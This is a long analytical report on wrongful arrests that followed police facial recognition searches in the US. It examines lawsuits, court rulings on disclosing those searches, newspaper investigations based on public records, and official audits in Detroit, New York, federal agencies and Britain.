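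All of this is one side's account. The Jacksonville Beach police have said only that they submit every warrant request to the state attorney's office, which decides whether to go ahead. The Pinellas County sheriff's office runs a face search system that police across Florida use. After Dillon sued, it said that search results "are never 'matches'" and that the officer had been wrong to find probable cause from one alone. The Pinellas sheriff had been a defendant himself, so he had a reason to blame Jacksonville Beach.

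In June 2026, the ACLU of Florida's *Complaint* (2026) identified FACES, the Pinellas system, as the source of Dillon's name. It described a system that handled more than 8,000 searches a month and alleged that its operator did no internal audits of accuracy or of how other agencies used it. The amended complaint in July dropped the sheriff as a defendant and no longer named the system behind the match. Almost two years after the arrest, Dillon's lawyers apparently were not certain which software had misidentified him. They also did not have the candidate list or know how many other people were on it.

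Some of what is known about these cases did not come from police files. According to the complaint, the officer did not record his phone call with Dillon anywhere in the case file. If that is right, court disclosure alone would not have revealed the call, and the judge and prosecutors had no way of knowing that Dillon had denied everything and offered to cooperate.

### Osorio, Woodruff and the question of what the officer knew

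Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit over his 2024 arrest in Kentucky has cleared its first obstacle. Prosecutors dropped the check fraud charges in 2025, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the check. He then sued Florence police detective Ryan Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution, ID Tech reports.

Judge S. Chad Meredith, who ruled on November 6, 2026 that a match alone cannot justify an arrest, also declined to grant Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage. This defense protects officials from having to pay damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established, and Kilmer argued that Osorio had not identified one. The decision suggests that officers could not escape liability merely because the software was new, at least if they had nothing else to go on and the facts are as Osorio describes them. According to the complaint,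 the Florence police already had a policy against using face recognition alone to identify a suspect, so the principle should not have surprised the detective. However, a department's policy is not constitutional law, and Kilmer can raise the defense again once both sides have produced evidence.

In 2025, Judge Judith Levy dismissed Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit against the officer who had prepared the warrant for her arrest. Levy found the arrest and Woodruff's hours in jail "troubling for many reasons", but Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, and the officer had not been immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025).

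In Woodruff's case, unlike Osorio's, police had a photo lineup as well as the face search. The ACLU (2024) challenged the lineup in a brief supporting Woodruff, arguing that a witness identification based solely on a face search is "inherently suggestive". If Levy had accepted that the lineup only repeated the software's error, Woodruff would have been in much the same position as Osorio. Whether a witness's pick counts as separate evidence is disputed and can decide a case, and neither judge's ruling binds other courts.

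Unfortunately, Levy's reasoning can favor an officer who never checks an alibi. Courts judge probable cause by what the officer knew, so an officer who doesn't check has less to leave out. The officer in Dillon's case requested the license plate search himself, and the negative result is now among the strongest points against him. If he had skipped the search, Dillon's lawyers would have had to argue that he should have investigated further, which is usually harder to win than a claim that he hid what he had found.

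A lawsuit can expose an error even if the plaintiff loses, as Woodruff did. In August 2023, national newspapers reported her arrest because she had sued. The police chief then confirmed the face search at a press conference, and Detroit later changed its practice.

### Defendants who ask to see the search

Criminal defendants have another way to get the records. Under the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland*, prosecutors must disclose evidence that is favorable to the accused and could affect the outcome. A candidate list can be such evidence, but courts have not always agreed. Willie Allen Lynch could not get enough material to challenge his match. The ACLU says the software had assigned low confidence to the match. An analyst still sent officers his photo and criminal history and told them he was the likely culprit.

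New Jersey has gone furthest toward a clear rule on disclosure. Detectives there used a face search in a robbery investigation and charged Francisco Arteaga. In May 2022, a trial judge refused his request for details of the search. An appeals court reversed that order in 2023, in an opinion by Judge Mawla, and granted all thirteen items Arteaga had requested, including the software's source code. An expert for Arteaga had explained why his defense needed them.

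Lawyers in other New Jersey cases began to ask for the same thirteen items. One represented Tybear Miles, who faces a murder charge over a June 2021 shooting in Jersey City. An informant watched street footage recorded two blocks from the shooting, recognized a man he knew as "Fat Daddy" and gave an officer the man's Instagram username. The officer ran the profile picture through a face search and got Miles's name along with several others. Miles's sister and his ex-girlfriend later recognized him in images from another camera, but nobody identified him as the shooter.

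In *State v. Tybear Miles*, Justice Fasciale (2026) wrote for a unanimous New Jersey Supreme Court that the prosecution must disclose which face recognition tools and materials police used, and how they used them. The court rejected the prosecutors' argument that the search was irrelevant because they would not use it at trial and the informant would have led them to Miles anyway. Miles could use the disclosed information to question the witnesses' identifications, attack the investigation or suggest that someone else did it. The court also ruled that *Arteaga* is not a checklist for every case. It left the question of disclosing the source code for later, partly because Miles did not yet know whether he needed it.

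For the kind of error in the known wrongful arrests, basic information about the search probably matters more than the source code. Robert Williams's lawyers could have used the grainy still, the ranking and the analyst's notes to show how weak the match was, without seeing the code. Source code might reveal a flaw that affects many searches, but independent laboratory tests would often be a more practical way to find one.

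The few pages Miles received before the ruling appear to cover two searches, each with a list of ten candidates. Miles ranked eighth on one list, and five different pictures of him took the first five places on the other. The police report called the outcome "a positive match", which fits the second list far better than the first. It is unclear who produced either list. The New Jersey State Police wrote that they had no record of a request in the case, under Miles's name or the case number.

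The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) welcomes the ruling and describes it as requiring disclosure of any use of the technology in a criminal case. The center, a civil liberties group known as EPIC, had filed a brief in support of disclosure. The opinion is somewhat narrower. Fasciale wrote that the basic information will be the minimum "in most cases" and that what else must be disclosed depends on the facts. The ruling came five years after the shooting and concerned a man who already knew that police had searched for his face.

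In August 2025 the Appellate Court of Maryland reversed a conviction in a case where records of the face recognition search did not exist, according to the Public Justice Center's *Failing to disclose use of facial recognition technology in criminal cases* (2025). The center had filed a brief supporting the defendant, Johnson. Prosecutors in Montgomery County, one of the counties that had charged Kimberlee Williams, told Johnson only days before his trial that police had identified him with face recognition. They could not name the program or say whether it had returned anyone else. The trial judge offered a postponement, but Johnson had already spent a year in jail and chose to go ahead, and the court convicted him. The appellate court reasoned that more time would not have helped Johnson because the state had nothing more to give him.

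Reversals like this give prosecutors a reason to ask police for the search records early, and police a reason to keep them. Without a penalty like this, a department that kept no log would be better off than one that kept careful records.

Judges and grand juries have also acted without knowing about a facial recognition search. Cleveland police used Clearview AI to identify Qeyeon Tolbert as a suspect in a killing and then obtained a warrant to search his home. An officer later testified that the software had returned "multiple photos of multiple people". According to the ACLU of Ohio, police had concealed from the judge who issued the warrant that they were relying on face recognition. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that the trial judge, Richard McMonagle, threw out the evidence from the home and compared the match to an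 anonymous informant's tip. Prosecutors appealed. The defense lawyers' association NACDL argued in a brief that the detective's statements in the warrant application were intentionally or recklessly false.

A facial recognition match is like an anonymous tip in that either can justify further investigation, but neither can establish probable cause alone. However, a laboratory can measure how often a facial recognition program is wrong under given conditions, which nobody can do for an anonymous caller. A judge can't ask for that measurement without knowing that police used the program.

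Javier Lorenzano-Nunez, one of the 16 people in the count of wrongful arrests, was charged in a cold case in Phoenix. A judge sent the case back after ruling that the detective had given misleading testimony to the grand jury, the group of citizens who decide whether to bring charges. Records show that the detective did not mention face recognition, ABC15 reports. Police had been looking for a man named Gilbert Noel Sanchez Rosado, and official records listed that name as an alias of Lorenzano-Nunez. The defense alleged that the alias was there only because police and prosecutors had added it during the investigation. If so, anyone who looked him up afterward would have found apparent confirmation of the match.

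Of these defendants, only Lorenzano-Nunez has been shown to be innocent. A court can throw out evidence or reverse a conviction for reasons unrelated to guilt, so the cases of Arteaga, Miles, Johnson and Tolbert do not add to the number of known wrongful arrests. They do show how police use the software and what officers leave out of their paperwork.

### Why most errors would never reach a courtroom

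A person has to know about a face search before he can sue over it. Kimberlee Williams was too late to sue for malicious prosecution, so in April 2026 the ACLU sent administrative complaints to three Maryland police departments. It asked them to apologize publicly and to stop relying on searches by outsiders, according to the ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*. Such complaints can draw attention to a case, but they do not force anyone to testify or hand over documents.

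Criminal defendants face a similar problem because, by the time their lawyers see the file, the case may rest on evidence that police found after the facial recognition search, such as a vehicle or a confession. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* warns that the step linking the defendant to the crime can then stay hidden, so the lawyer has no reason to challenge it. The New Jersey ruling helps only people charged with a crime, and Lesley (2026), in *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*, asks what it leaves for everyone else. Someone whom officers question and release after a false match may never have a case file to check.

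A guilty plea removes the trial at which a lawyer could have questioned the identification, and it makes a later lawsuit difficult. Since the Supreme Court's 1994 decision in *Heck v. Humphrey*, people generally cannot win damages on a claim that implies their conviction was wrong unless they first get the conviction overturned. An innocent person who pleaded guilty would therefore have to prove the error without the tools that a lawsuit provides for finding it.

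People may be unable to afford a lawsuit even after prosecutors drop the charges against them. Dillon borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to get out of jail, then paid a defense lawyer several thousand dollars, all before any suit against the police. Robert Williams's case took more than three years, and by the end he had five lawyers and four student attorneys from two branches of the ACLU and a University of Michigan law clinic. A private lawyer working for a share of the payout would have to weigh that much work against the likely damages for a detention like Williams's, which lasted 30 hours. Longer detention raises the likely damages, so lawyers have more reason to take the worst cases, and someone jailed for one night because of a false match may not find a lawyer.

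Settlements compensate people, but they can also stop the search for facts. Williams settled after his lawyers had collected documents and depositions, many of which the ACLU published. If he had settled earlier, he might have received the same money and the public might have learned much less. A Louisiana police department paid $200,000 to settle Randal Quran Reid's lawsuit. In Reno, the Peppermill casino settled with Killinger before trial. The casino ran the system that had identified him as a "100 percent match", so its staff and its supplier are best placed to explain that figure. Killinger's lawyers can still try to get their testimony for the case against the city, unless that case settles too.

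## Journalism: what reporters found through interviews and public records

A lawsuit begins with someone who already suspects that software played a part in an arrest, but reporters can start with less, such as a tip from a lawyer or a police department's log of face searches. Many of their articles tell one person's story, usually after a lawyer or an advocacy group has found the error. Others trace a search that police left out of their paperwork. The most ambitious projects collect records from dozens of departments, which can show how police treat search results in cases nobody has complained about.

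### Whether the first story brought out the others

Robert Williams's arrest was the first to become public, in June 2020, but police had made the same mistake at least twice before, arresting Nijeer Parks in February 2019 and Michael Oliver that July. The Detroit Free Press reported Oliver's case in July 2020 and the New York Times reported Parks's that December, so the three cases became public in the reverse of the order in which they happened.

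The order in which the three cases came out is weak evidence that the Williams story brought the older ones to light. Three cases can come out in six different orders, so chance alone would produce an exact reversal one time in six. Other events could also explain the timing. Protests over the murder of George Floyd had made policing a leading national story that June, and IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all announced that they would not sell face recognition to police, at least for a time. These events gave reporters reason to look for such cases even without the Williams story.

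The link is more convincing for Oliver, because the same police department had arrested both men and his story appeared within weeks of Williams's, almost a year after a judge dismissed Oliver's case.

Parks probably would have come forward even without the Williams story. New Jersey gives people two years to sue over a false arrest, so his deadline was in early 2021, and he sued in late 2020. The Williams story may still have brought his suit more attention. By then reporters could present Parks as the third man in a series of such cases, which makes a better national story than one man's dispute with a suburban police force.

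If publicity brought even one of these cases to light, then when cases become public depends partly on press attention. A cluster of new reports does not necessarily mean that police have started making more mistakes.

### The "credible source" in Randal Quran Reid's warrant

Georgia police stopped Randal Quran Reid on an interstate the day after Thanksgiving in 2022, while he was driving to his mother's home. They told him he was wanted in Louisiana, a state he says he had never visited, according to an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2023). Someone had used stolen credit cards to buy luxury purses at a consignment shop in Metairie, a suburb of New Orleans.

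The detective from the Jefferson Parish Sheriff's Office swore in his affidavit that "a credible source" had advised him to look at Reid, but the source was Clearview AI. A judge or reporter reading the affidavit would most likely have assumed the source was a human informant, since nothing in it would have led them to ask about software.

The search came to light through Reid's lawyers, one of whom told him about it when he had already been in jail for days, according to The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024). Tommy Calogero, his lawyer in Louisiana, pointed out to the sheriff's office that Reid had a mole on his face and the man in the surveillance image did not. Unlike Oliver's tattoos, the mole was on the part of the body the software and the detective were supposed to compare. Reid got out after six days in jail.

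The New Orleans *Times-Picayune* published the story on January 2, 2023, about five weeks after the arrest. *JPSO used facial recognition technology to arrest a man* (2023) relied on Calogero for the claim of a false match, and he had an obvious interest in blaming the technology. Better evidence followed that same month, when a deputy chief reminded commanders in a memo that face recognition was meant to generate leads and that an arrest needed further evidence, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. The sheriff's office had been using Clearview since 2019, and Reid's lawsuit alleged that it had no formal policy or training on the software.

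A Baton Rouge detective used the first detective's identification to get a second warrant against Reid, for a similar theft of more than $10,000 worth of Chanel and Louis Vuitton goods. As with Kimberlee Williams, a second agency treated the first agency's guess as fact.

The sheriff's office also obtained warrants against two other people, both New Orleans residents, over the Metairie theft and later recalled them. Those affidavits also cited "a credible source", and the same judge signed them. The phrase would attract no attention in a single affidavit, but its use in all three makes it plausible that face searches produced the other two names as well. A recalled warrant does not prove innocence, and the two residents are not in the count of 16 known wrongful arrests.

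Reid settled with the sheriff's office for $200,000 on May 13, 2025. The office admitted no fault.

### Comparing police logs with court files

Reid's case came out because a lawyer told a reporter about it. For their October 2024 investigation, Douglas MacMillan, David Ovalle and Aaron Schaffer of the Washington Post instead spent six months requesting internal records from more than 100 police departments that had publicly said they used face recognition to identify suspects. More than 40 sent data about their use of it. Only 30, in 15 states, also sent incident reports and arrest warrants, which covered more than 1,000 investigations over four years.

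The reporters then checked court records for the same cases to see whether any public document mentioned the search, and contacted the defendants or their lawyers where they could. Police logs showed that a search had taken place, and court files showed what the defendant could have known about it, so comparing them revealed what police had withheld. The Washington Post found that the vast majority of the people it reached did not know that software had helped to identify them.

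Some of the official explanations were misleading. After a man beat up a stranger in Evansville, Indiana, police wrote that they had recognized the attacker by his tattooed arms, his long hair and old booking photos. In Pflugerville, Texas, police credited "investigative databases" with identifying a man who had helped steal $12,500 in merchandise from a cosmetics store. Internal records showed that police had run a facial recognition search in both cases. Police in Coral Springs, Florida, attached a message to every search result telling officers not to document the lead. Their deputy chief said the department would reveal the source if anyone asked during a criminal case, but a lawyer who sees no record of a search has little reason to ask.

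Legal requirements can lead police departments to disclose more of their facial recognition use. Police in Arvada, Colorado, produced documents showing that they had disclosed every use of the software since a state law began requiring disclosure in 2022.

Miami's police kept detailed logs, so the reporters could calculate how often people who were arrested were told about the software. Over four years, the department ran 2,500 searches in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. Only about a dozen of the people arrested, or 1 in 16, were told about the software. The county's chief public defender did not know how many of his clients were among those arrested until the reporters gave him a list.

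The Miami figure has some weaknesses. The reporters could not contact everyone, so a few more people may have known. In some cases the log listed a "Positive ID" from the software even though the victim already knew the suspect. The department said that officers sometimes used the tool to find a known person's social media accounts. Failing to disclose that kind of search harms the defense much less, but the department did not say how many cases involved one.

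After seeing the findings, Miami's police and prosecutors said they would require clearer disclosure. But the state attorney's office would not commit to reviewing the 186 cases, and a senior prosecutor there told the reporters it was "more important for us to work on a policy moving forward". A new policy would not help any innocent person among the 50 or more people already convicted, and the newspaper did not have the means to reinvestigate every case itself.

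### Arrests without independent evidence

The same three reporters next investigated what police had done to check the software's suggestions. For The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (January 2025), they used contracts, news reports and records requests to identify 75 departments that used face recognition. Forty of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. The records from 17 of those lacked enough detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the other 23, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies.

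Fifteen of 23 departments is 65 percent, but the true share could be much lower or higher because records are missing. If none of the 17 departments with thin files had made such an arrest, the share among all 40 would be 38 percent (15 departments). If all of them had, it would be 80 percent (32 departments). The same reasoning gives a range of 20 to 89 percent for all 75 departments. Even the lowest figure means the practice extended beyond Detroit and a few other places.

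The 65 percent is also a share of departments, not of arrests. A single arrest without independent evidence was enough to put a department among the 15, however many careful arrests it had made. A person arrested without such evidence may still be guilty. The reporters found four such arrests in Florence, Kentucky. One of the four people pleaded guilty to theft, and the other cases were still pending in January 2025.

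Police in Florence also arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024. His charges were dropped in 2025, so he may have been one of the three people still waiting, but the article did not name them. The newspaper drew attention to the department's practice almost two years before the federal ruling in his lawsuit that ID Tech reported. The local prosecutor defended the practice to the reporters, saying officers must be allowed to use "common sense".

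How bad the result looks depends partly on what counts as independent confirmation of a match. The reporters did not count an officer's comparison of the two faces, or a witness picking the software's candidate from a set of photos. This rule is sensible because both can repeat the software's mistake. But the judge who dismissed Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit did not discount the witness's choice of her photo, and some of the departments would say that they had corroborated their matches.

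*Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, argued that the investigation had exposed bad policing and that the software was, if anything, "too good at its job" because it finds such close look-alikes. The case files support the charge of bad policing. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", and in another they wrote that the software had "immediately and unquestionably" identified a thief. But the files can't show that the software worked well, because they record what officers did after a search, not how often the search returned the wrong person.

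### Christopher Gatlin and Jason Vernau

The January article counted eight wrongful arrests, two of which no one had reported before. They show errors of very different kinds.

Two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform outside St. Louis in December 2020. Months later, a detective ran a face search on a blurry still of one attacker, who was wearing a hood and a surgical mask. The search compared the image with more than 250,000 mugshots and returned several possible matches, including Christopher Gatlin. Feldman had a brain injury from the attack and told police that he remembered very little. When officers showed him six photos in August 2021, he put Gatlin's in the discard pile and pointed to another man. The officers did not accept that answer, and one asked him to think about the attacker's complexion and clothes and to picture the men in a stocking cap. Feldman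 then chose Gatlin.

Officially, this was a victim's identification, and it was the only evidence police had when they filed the complaint. An officer's body camera had recorded the whole scene. Prosecutors and defense lawyers both had a police report that mentioned the recording, but the prosecutor learned of it only when an officer brought it up in a deposition months after the arrest. A judge watched the video in February 2024 and barred the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges in March. Gatlin had spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. His story became public almost three and a half years after his arrest.

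Gatlin's public defender, Brooke Lima, had never heard of police using face recognition until she saw it mentioned in his police report. She then researched the technology and challenged the quality of the image. Most of the defendants in the October study had no mention of face recognition in their files.

Miami police held Jason Vernau for three days in July 2024 over a fraudulent $36,000 check, after running a face search on an image from a bank's surveillance camera. The software correctly identified Vernau as the person in the image, but a bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip. Vernau had been at the same branch on the same day to cash a legitimate check for $1,500. Comparing the time on the video with the time of the fraud would have exposed the mistake.

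No test of the software's accuracy could have predicted this arrest, because the software matched Vernau's face correctly but police had searched for the wrong person. The Washington Post included Vernau among its eight cases, but the count of 16 based on the ACLU's list leaves him out. He should be included in a count of innocent people jailed because police trusted a face search, but not in a count of false matches.

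### "Nick" and the effect of expungement

The more complete a person's exoneration, the harder the arrest can be to find. In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, Payne (2026) investigated the arrest of a 38-year-old man in Jacksonville whom the Florida Trib, a news site, calls Nick. After an undercover sting, the local sheriff's office charged him with soliciting a child online and unlawful use of a two-way communication device. He had committed neither crime. The case cost him $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter for a time. According to *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026), the lead officer relied on face recognition instead of fully investigating.

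A judge then ordered the case expunged. In Florida, this generally means that police, prosecutors and courts must destroy their records of the arrest, while the state's law enforcement department keeps a confidential copy. In most situations, the person may lawfully deny that the arrest happened. Expungement helps Nick because a charge of soliciting a child is one of the most harmful entries on a background check.

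Expungement makes wrongful arrests harder to count. People can usually have an arrest expunged only if they were not convicted, so wrongful arrests disappear from the files while convictions remain. If a reporter asked a Florida department for every arrest that followed a face search, the department could honestly provide every record it had and still omit the innocent people. The Washington Post's collection probably has gaps of this kind, and nobody can tell how many. Vernau told the Post's reporters that he was still trying to have the charges removed from his record.

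A police report in Nick's case was supposed to be expunged, but it survived, and a picture of it appeared with Payne's article. It would be better if the public could learn of such errors without an agency failing to carry out a judge's order. A department could log face searches and their outcomes without names, which would keep a record of the error and still protect the person.

The mistake is also missing from the "Brady list," which Jacksonville prosecutors keep so that they can warn defense lawyers about officers whose credibility is in doubt. Prosecutors did not add the lead officer because the list is generally for officers who have been dishonest or been arrested, not for those who made mistakes, a spokesman told the Trib. That rule makes sense for judging whether an officer lies, but it means the next person this officer arrests after a face search will not learn about Nick from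 the list.

Jalil Richardson and Robert Dillon were also arrested after matches from the Jacksonville sheriff's office, so Nick's arrest is at least the third. His case raises the number of known cases from 16 to 17, or to 18 if Vernau's is included.

### What reporters cannot reach

Public records can be expensive even when they exist. In 2026, the local news outlet BridgeDetroit wanted to know how many face searches the Michigan State Police had run for Detroit's police since 2020. A state police spokesman told it to file a records request, which would have cost $1,000. The outlet narrowed its request and kept waiting. If 100 departments charged that much, the records for a survey like the Washington Post's would cost $100,000, which few local newsrooms could afford.

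Detroit police report their facial recognition searches to a civilian oversight board, so BridgeDetroit could establish that there were 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. But the department said it had no data on how many searches had led to an arrest or a conviction. Without the number of arrests, nobody can calculate what share of them were wrong.

Departments that keep no records, or refuse to share them, may also differ from the ones that answered. Clearview AI has told potential investors that 3,100 US police departments use its tools. The 23 departments with detailed files would make up less than 1 percent of that number even if all of them were Clearview customers. Departments that document their searches and hand over the files are probably more careful than average, in which case the study understates the problem. It could also overstate the problem, since some departments may corroborate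 matches without recording it, but several that denied making arrests based on a match alone would not provide documents to support this.

The people in these stories are not a random sample either. Charges had been dismissed against all eight in the Washington Post's count, which gave reporters a reason to believe them. Most of the known cases involve people with strong proof of innocence, but Gatlin is a partial exception. He thinks he was at home with his family on the morning of the attack, but he is not certain and cannot prove it, because police first approached him eight months later. His case collapsed only after a video showed officers steering a witness. Adding him and Vernau, whose bank records could have cleared him, to the earlier tally gives ten people with strong proof and three without. This lowers the odds from 4.5 to about 3.3, so the known cases still lean toward people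 who could prove their innocence.

A 2023 New Jersey ruling entitled Francisco Arteaga to details of the facial recognition search that led police to him. The Washington Post learned by interviewing him that the New York Police Department, which had run the search, refused to provide them, and that prosecutors reduced the charges. By then Arteaga had spent four years in jail awaiting trial. Arteaga then took a plea deal for second-degree robbery because, he said, he wanted to be with his two children again. He maintains that he is innocent, but without the search records reporters have little evidence to weigh against his guilty plea, and he isn't included in any of the counts of wrongful arrests.

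## Official audits: what police, prosecutors and oversight bodies checked

Police and prosecutors already hold the records that reporters have to request, so they could look for wrongful arrests without waiting for anyone to complain. Several official bodies have examined facial recognition searches by police, but hardly any checked whether police had arrested the right people. Most checked whether officers followed the rules or whether the software was accurate on test images.

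An audit can find that police followed the rules and the software was accurate even when police arrested innocent people. Miami police jailed Jason Vernau after the software correctly matched his face to a video clip, but it was the wrong clip. Conversely, an officer who breaks the rules may still arrest the culprit. Auditors have to check how the cases ended to find out how many innocent people police have arrested.

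### Detroit's weekly reports

Detroit's 2019 policy on face recognition required police to send weekly reports to the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian oversight board. Under the current policy, the reports must give the number of requests, the crimes involved, and how many searches did and did not produce a lead. Police must also tell the board about any confirmed violations of the policy. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) for the first days of January also charts the race and gender of the people in the probe images. It lists no violations and has no entry for leads that turned out to be wrong.

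The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2023) for one week in late June records two requests, both about aggravated assaults, and a "possible match" for each. It lists no searches that had violated policy since January. But police had arrested Porcha Woodruff that February after one of the year's searches, and the case against her had ended by the time of the report.

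The zero may well be correct, since the policy allows face searches for carjackings and the worst mistakes in Woodruff's case came after the search. Still, a board member could not have learned from the report that one of the searches had led to the arrest of an innocent woman.

Police record a possible match before anyone has investigated the person. *Facial Recognition* (2024), a Detroit Police Department presentation to the board, describes how one analyst picks a candidate from the search results, a second analyst reviews the choice and a supervisor approves it. The investigator then fills in a form with checkboxes for further evidence, such as a DNA match, a fingerprint hit or phone records, and two commanders mark whether they approve the arrest. The form has no line for how the case turned out. Adding one, to be filled in months later, would let the department start counting its errors.

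The board also receives an annual report in which police must evaluate how well the technology works and mention relevant lawsuits and settlements. The board can learn of a wrongful arrest from this report, but the policy guarantees this only if the person arrested sues.

The reports do show a steep fall in searches. In the table, the figures for 2020 and 2025 come from BridgeDetroit, and those for the years between come from the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025).

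| Year | Searches | Possible matches |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | about 69 |
| 2023 | 102 | 40 |
| 2024 | 27 | 15 |
| 2025 | 9 | 1 |

(The department later gave BridgeDetroit a figure of 28 for 2024.) Police credit the stricter rules they adopted after the settlement with Robert Williams. Whatever the cause, a single lead in 2025 could hardly have produced more than one wrongful arrest. If Detroit has no new cases for a few years, that will not show that its officers check leads better, because they will have had few to check.

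### Detroit's look-back audit

The settlement also required a look-back audit, which checks past cases for errors that nobody noticed at the time. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) gave the police department's own Civil Rights Division 180 days to review a log of face search requests that began in February 2017. The division had to identify every case up to August 10, 2023, in which a search produced a lead and police then made an arrest or obtained a warrant.

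For each case, the auditors had to find out whether police had held a lineup and whether they had a separate reason for the arrest, such as an outstanding warrant for another crime. The auditors also had to look for independent evidence against the person and list it in writing. If an arrest rested only on the lead, or only on the lead and a lineup, the department had to notify the prosecutor.

This procedure would probably have flagged Detroit's three known wrongful arrests (Michael Oliver, Robert Williams and Woodruff), because in each case police seem to have had little evidence beyond the facial recognition search and a lineup. That is mildly encouraging, although Williams's lawyers negotiated the terms with these cases in mind. The procedure would also flag guilty people whom police had arrested on weak evidence.

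An audit could miss an innocent person if the additional evidence was misleading. When a Maryland detective applied for charges against Kimberlee Williams, he cited her earlier arrest for bad checks. A lenient auditor might accept that arrest as independent evidence, although it doesn't show who was in the bank.

The audit was therefore designed to list weak cases. The agreement leaves it to prosecutors to investigate whether the person arrested in each case was innocent. It does not require anyone to notify that person or a defense lawyer, or to publish the results.

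The convictions on such a list probably deserve the most attention. Insurance Journal (2024) quoted Philip Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, as saying that people charged after a face search and a lineup "often face significant pressure to plead guilty". He thought the pressure was greater for people with criminal records, who face longer sentences and more suspicious police. Those people are also more likely to have a booking photo in the gallery.

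The audit was due around the end of 2024. In April 2026 a police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the audit was complete but could not immediately provide a summary. The department does not appear to have released any findings since. Outsiders cannot tell how many arrests the auditors flagged, if any, or whether prosecutors reopened any cases.

The department said it had no data on resulting arrests or convictions. This seems inconsistent with a completed audit, because the auditors had to start by listing every arrest and warrant that followed a lead over six and a half years. Perhaps the press office did not know about the list, or was thinking only of recent years. If the list exists, the department could publish the total without naming anyone.

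Police arrested LaDonna Crutchfield five months after the audit's cut-off date, so the audit cannot settle the dispute over her case. A later audit might have fewer records to check. The current policy requires police to keep an audit trail of their searches for at least one year, but Kimberlee Williams's case took almost five years to become public.

### What prosecutors could check

Police logs show who officers searched for using facial recognition, and prosecutors know how the cases ended. A prosecutor's office with access to the logs can identify cases where a search was followed by a dismissal and review those files first.

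The State Attorney's Office in Jacksonville may have done something like this to find the two cases of wrong suspects it named to Action News Jax, Jalil Richardson's and Robert Dillon's, but it did not explain how it found them. Prosecutors had dropped both cases after learning that the men were far from the crime, so they could have named the cases from memory. A total of two would be informative if the office had reviewed every prosecution that began with a face search. If it had only recalled the cases in the news, the total is almost no help in estimating how many others there are.

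The total is also too low because it leaves out the man known as Nick, whom the same sheriff's office arrested. A judge had ordered his case expunged, so prosecutors may no longer have had a file on it.

Detroit's new policy makes a better review possible. When a case involving a face search leads to charges, the investigator must give Wayne County prosecutors the reports on the search. The prosecutors could collect those reports and compare them with case outcomes once a year, though the policy does not require this.

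Banning facial recognition does not resolve cases in which police have already used it. Milwaukee's police no longer use the software, but such cases were still in the criminal justice system in September 2026, according to *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee's criminal justice* (Blake, 2026).

### Federal agencies and New York

In 2021 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 13 of the 14 federal agencies that used outside face recognition systems in criminal investigations did not track which systems their employees used. Such an agency could not begin a look-back audit, because it would not know whom to ask for records of its searches. In 2023 the GAO reported that seven law enforcement agencies had started using such services without requiring any training, and that their staff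 had run about 60,000 searches while no training was required. These findings concern rules and records, and do not show how many of the searches pointed to the wrong person.

In New York City, the Legal Aid Society (2025), which defends people who cannot afford a lawyer, asked the police department's inspector general to investigate violations of the department's face recognition policies. It made the request partly because of the arrest of Trevis Williams.

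The inspector general published a report on November 17, 2026. According to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, it found that police largely comply with a city law requiring them to publish policies on their surveillance tools, but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. *Biometrics* (2026), a post by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, counts about 26,000 searches and says some 8,700 of them, a third, were not checked by a supervisor.

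This is a large breach of procedure, but its effect on innocent people is unclear. If police knew which leads were wrong, they could compare the 8,700 unchecked searches with the other 17,300. A higher error rate among the unchecked searches would suggest that supervisors catch mistakes, provided the two groups involved similar images and crimes. If the rates were the same, the city might do better to assign the supervisors other work. Without records of which leads were wrong, an auditor can only recommend that everyone follow the procedure.

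State auditors had earlier found that the New York police had not "set a standard of acceptable accuracy", according to *State Audit Recommends Stronger Oversight of NYC’s Artificial Intelligence Programs*. The police therefore had no basis for judging any test result a failure.

Legal Aid says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the past five years. The Chief names only Trevis Williams, and the national count of 17 seems to omit most of the other six. If they became public and held up, the count would rise to at most 23. One organization with many clients in one city may know of more than a third as many cases as lawyers and reporters have documented nationwide. The inspector general's report includes Legal Aid's letter describing Williams's arrest, so in his case the defense lawyers informed the auditors.

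### British tests and inspections

Police face recognition receives more official scrutiny in Britain than in the United States. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software that British police use to search stored photos and found that it was biased. The Home Office, the government department in charge of policing, responded by asking the police inspectorate for an inspection, according to *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which represents police leaders, supported the request.

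A laboratory can find such a bias because its staff know who is in every test image. Police usually do not know this about the images in their own cases, so they could use biased software for years without seeing a pattern. Identifying the people whom officers wrongly suspected during that time would require a review of real searches, because a laboratory test cannot identify them.

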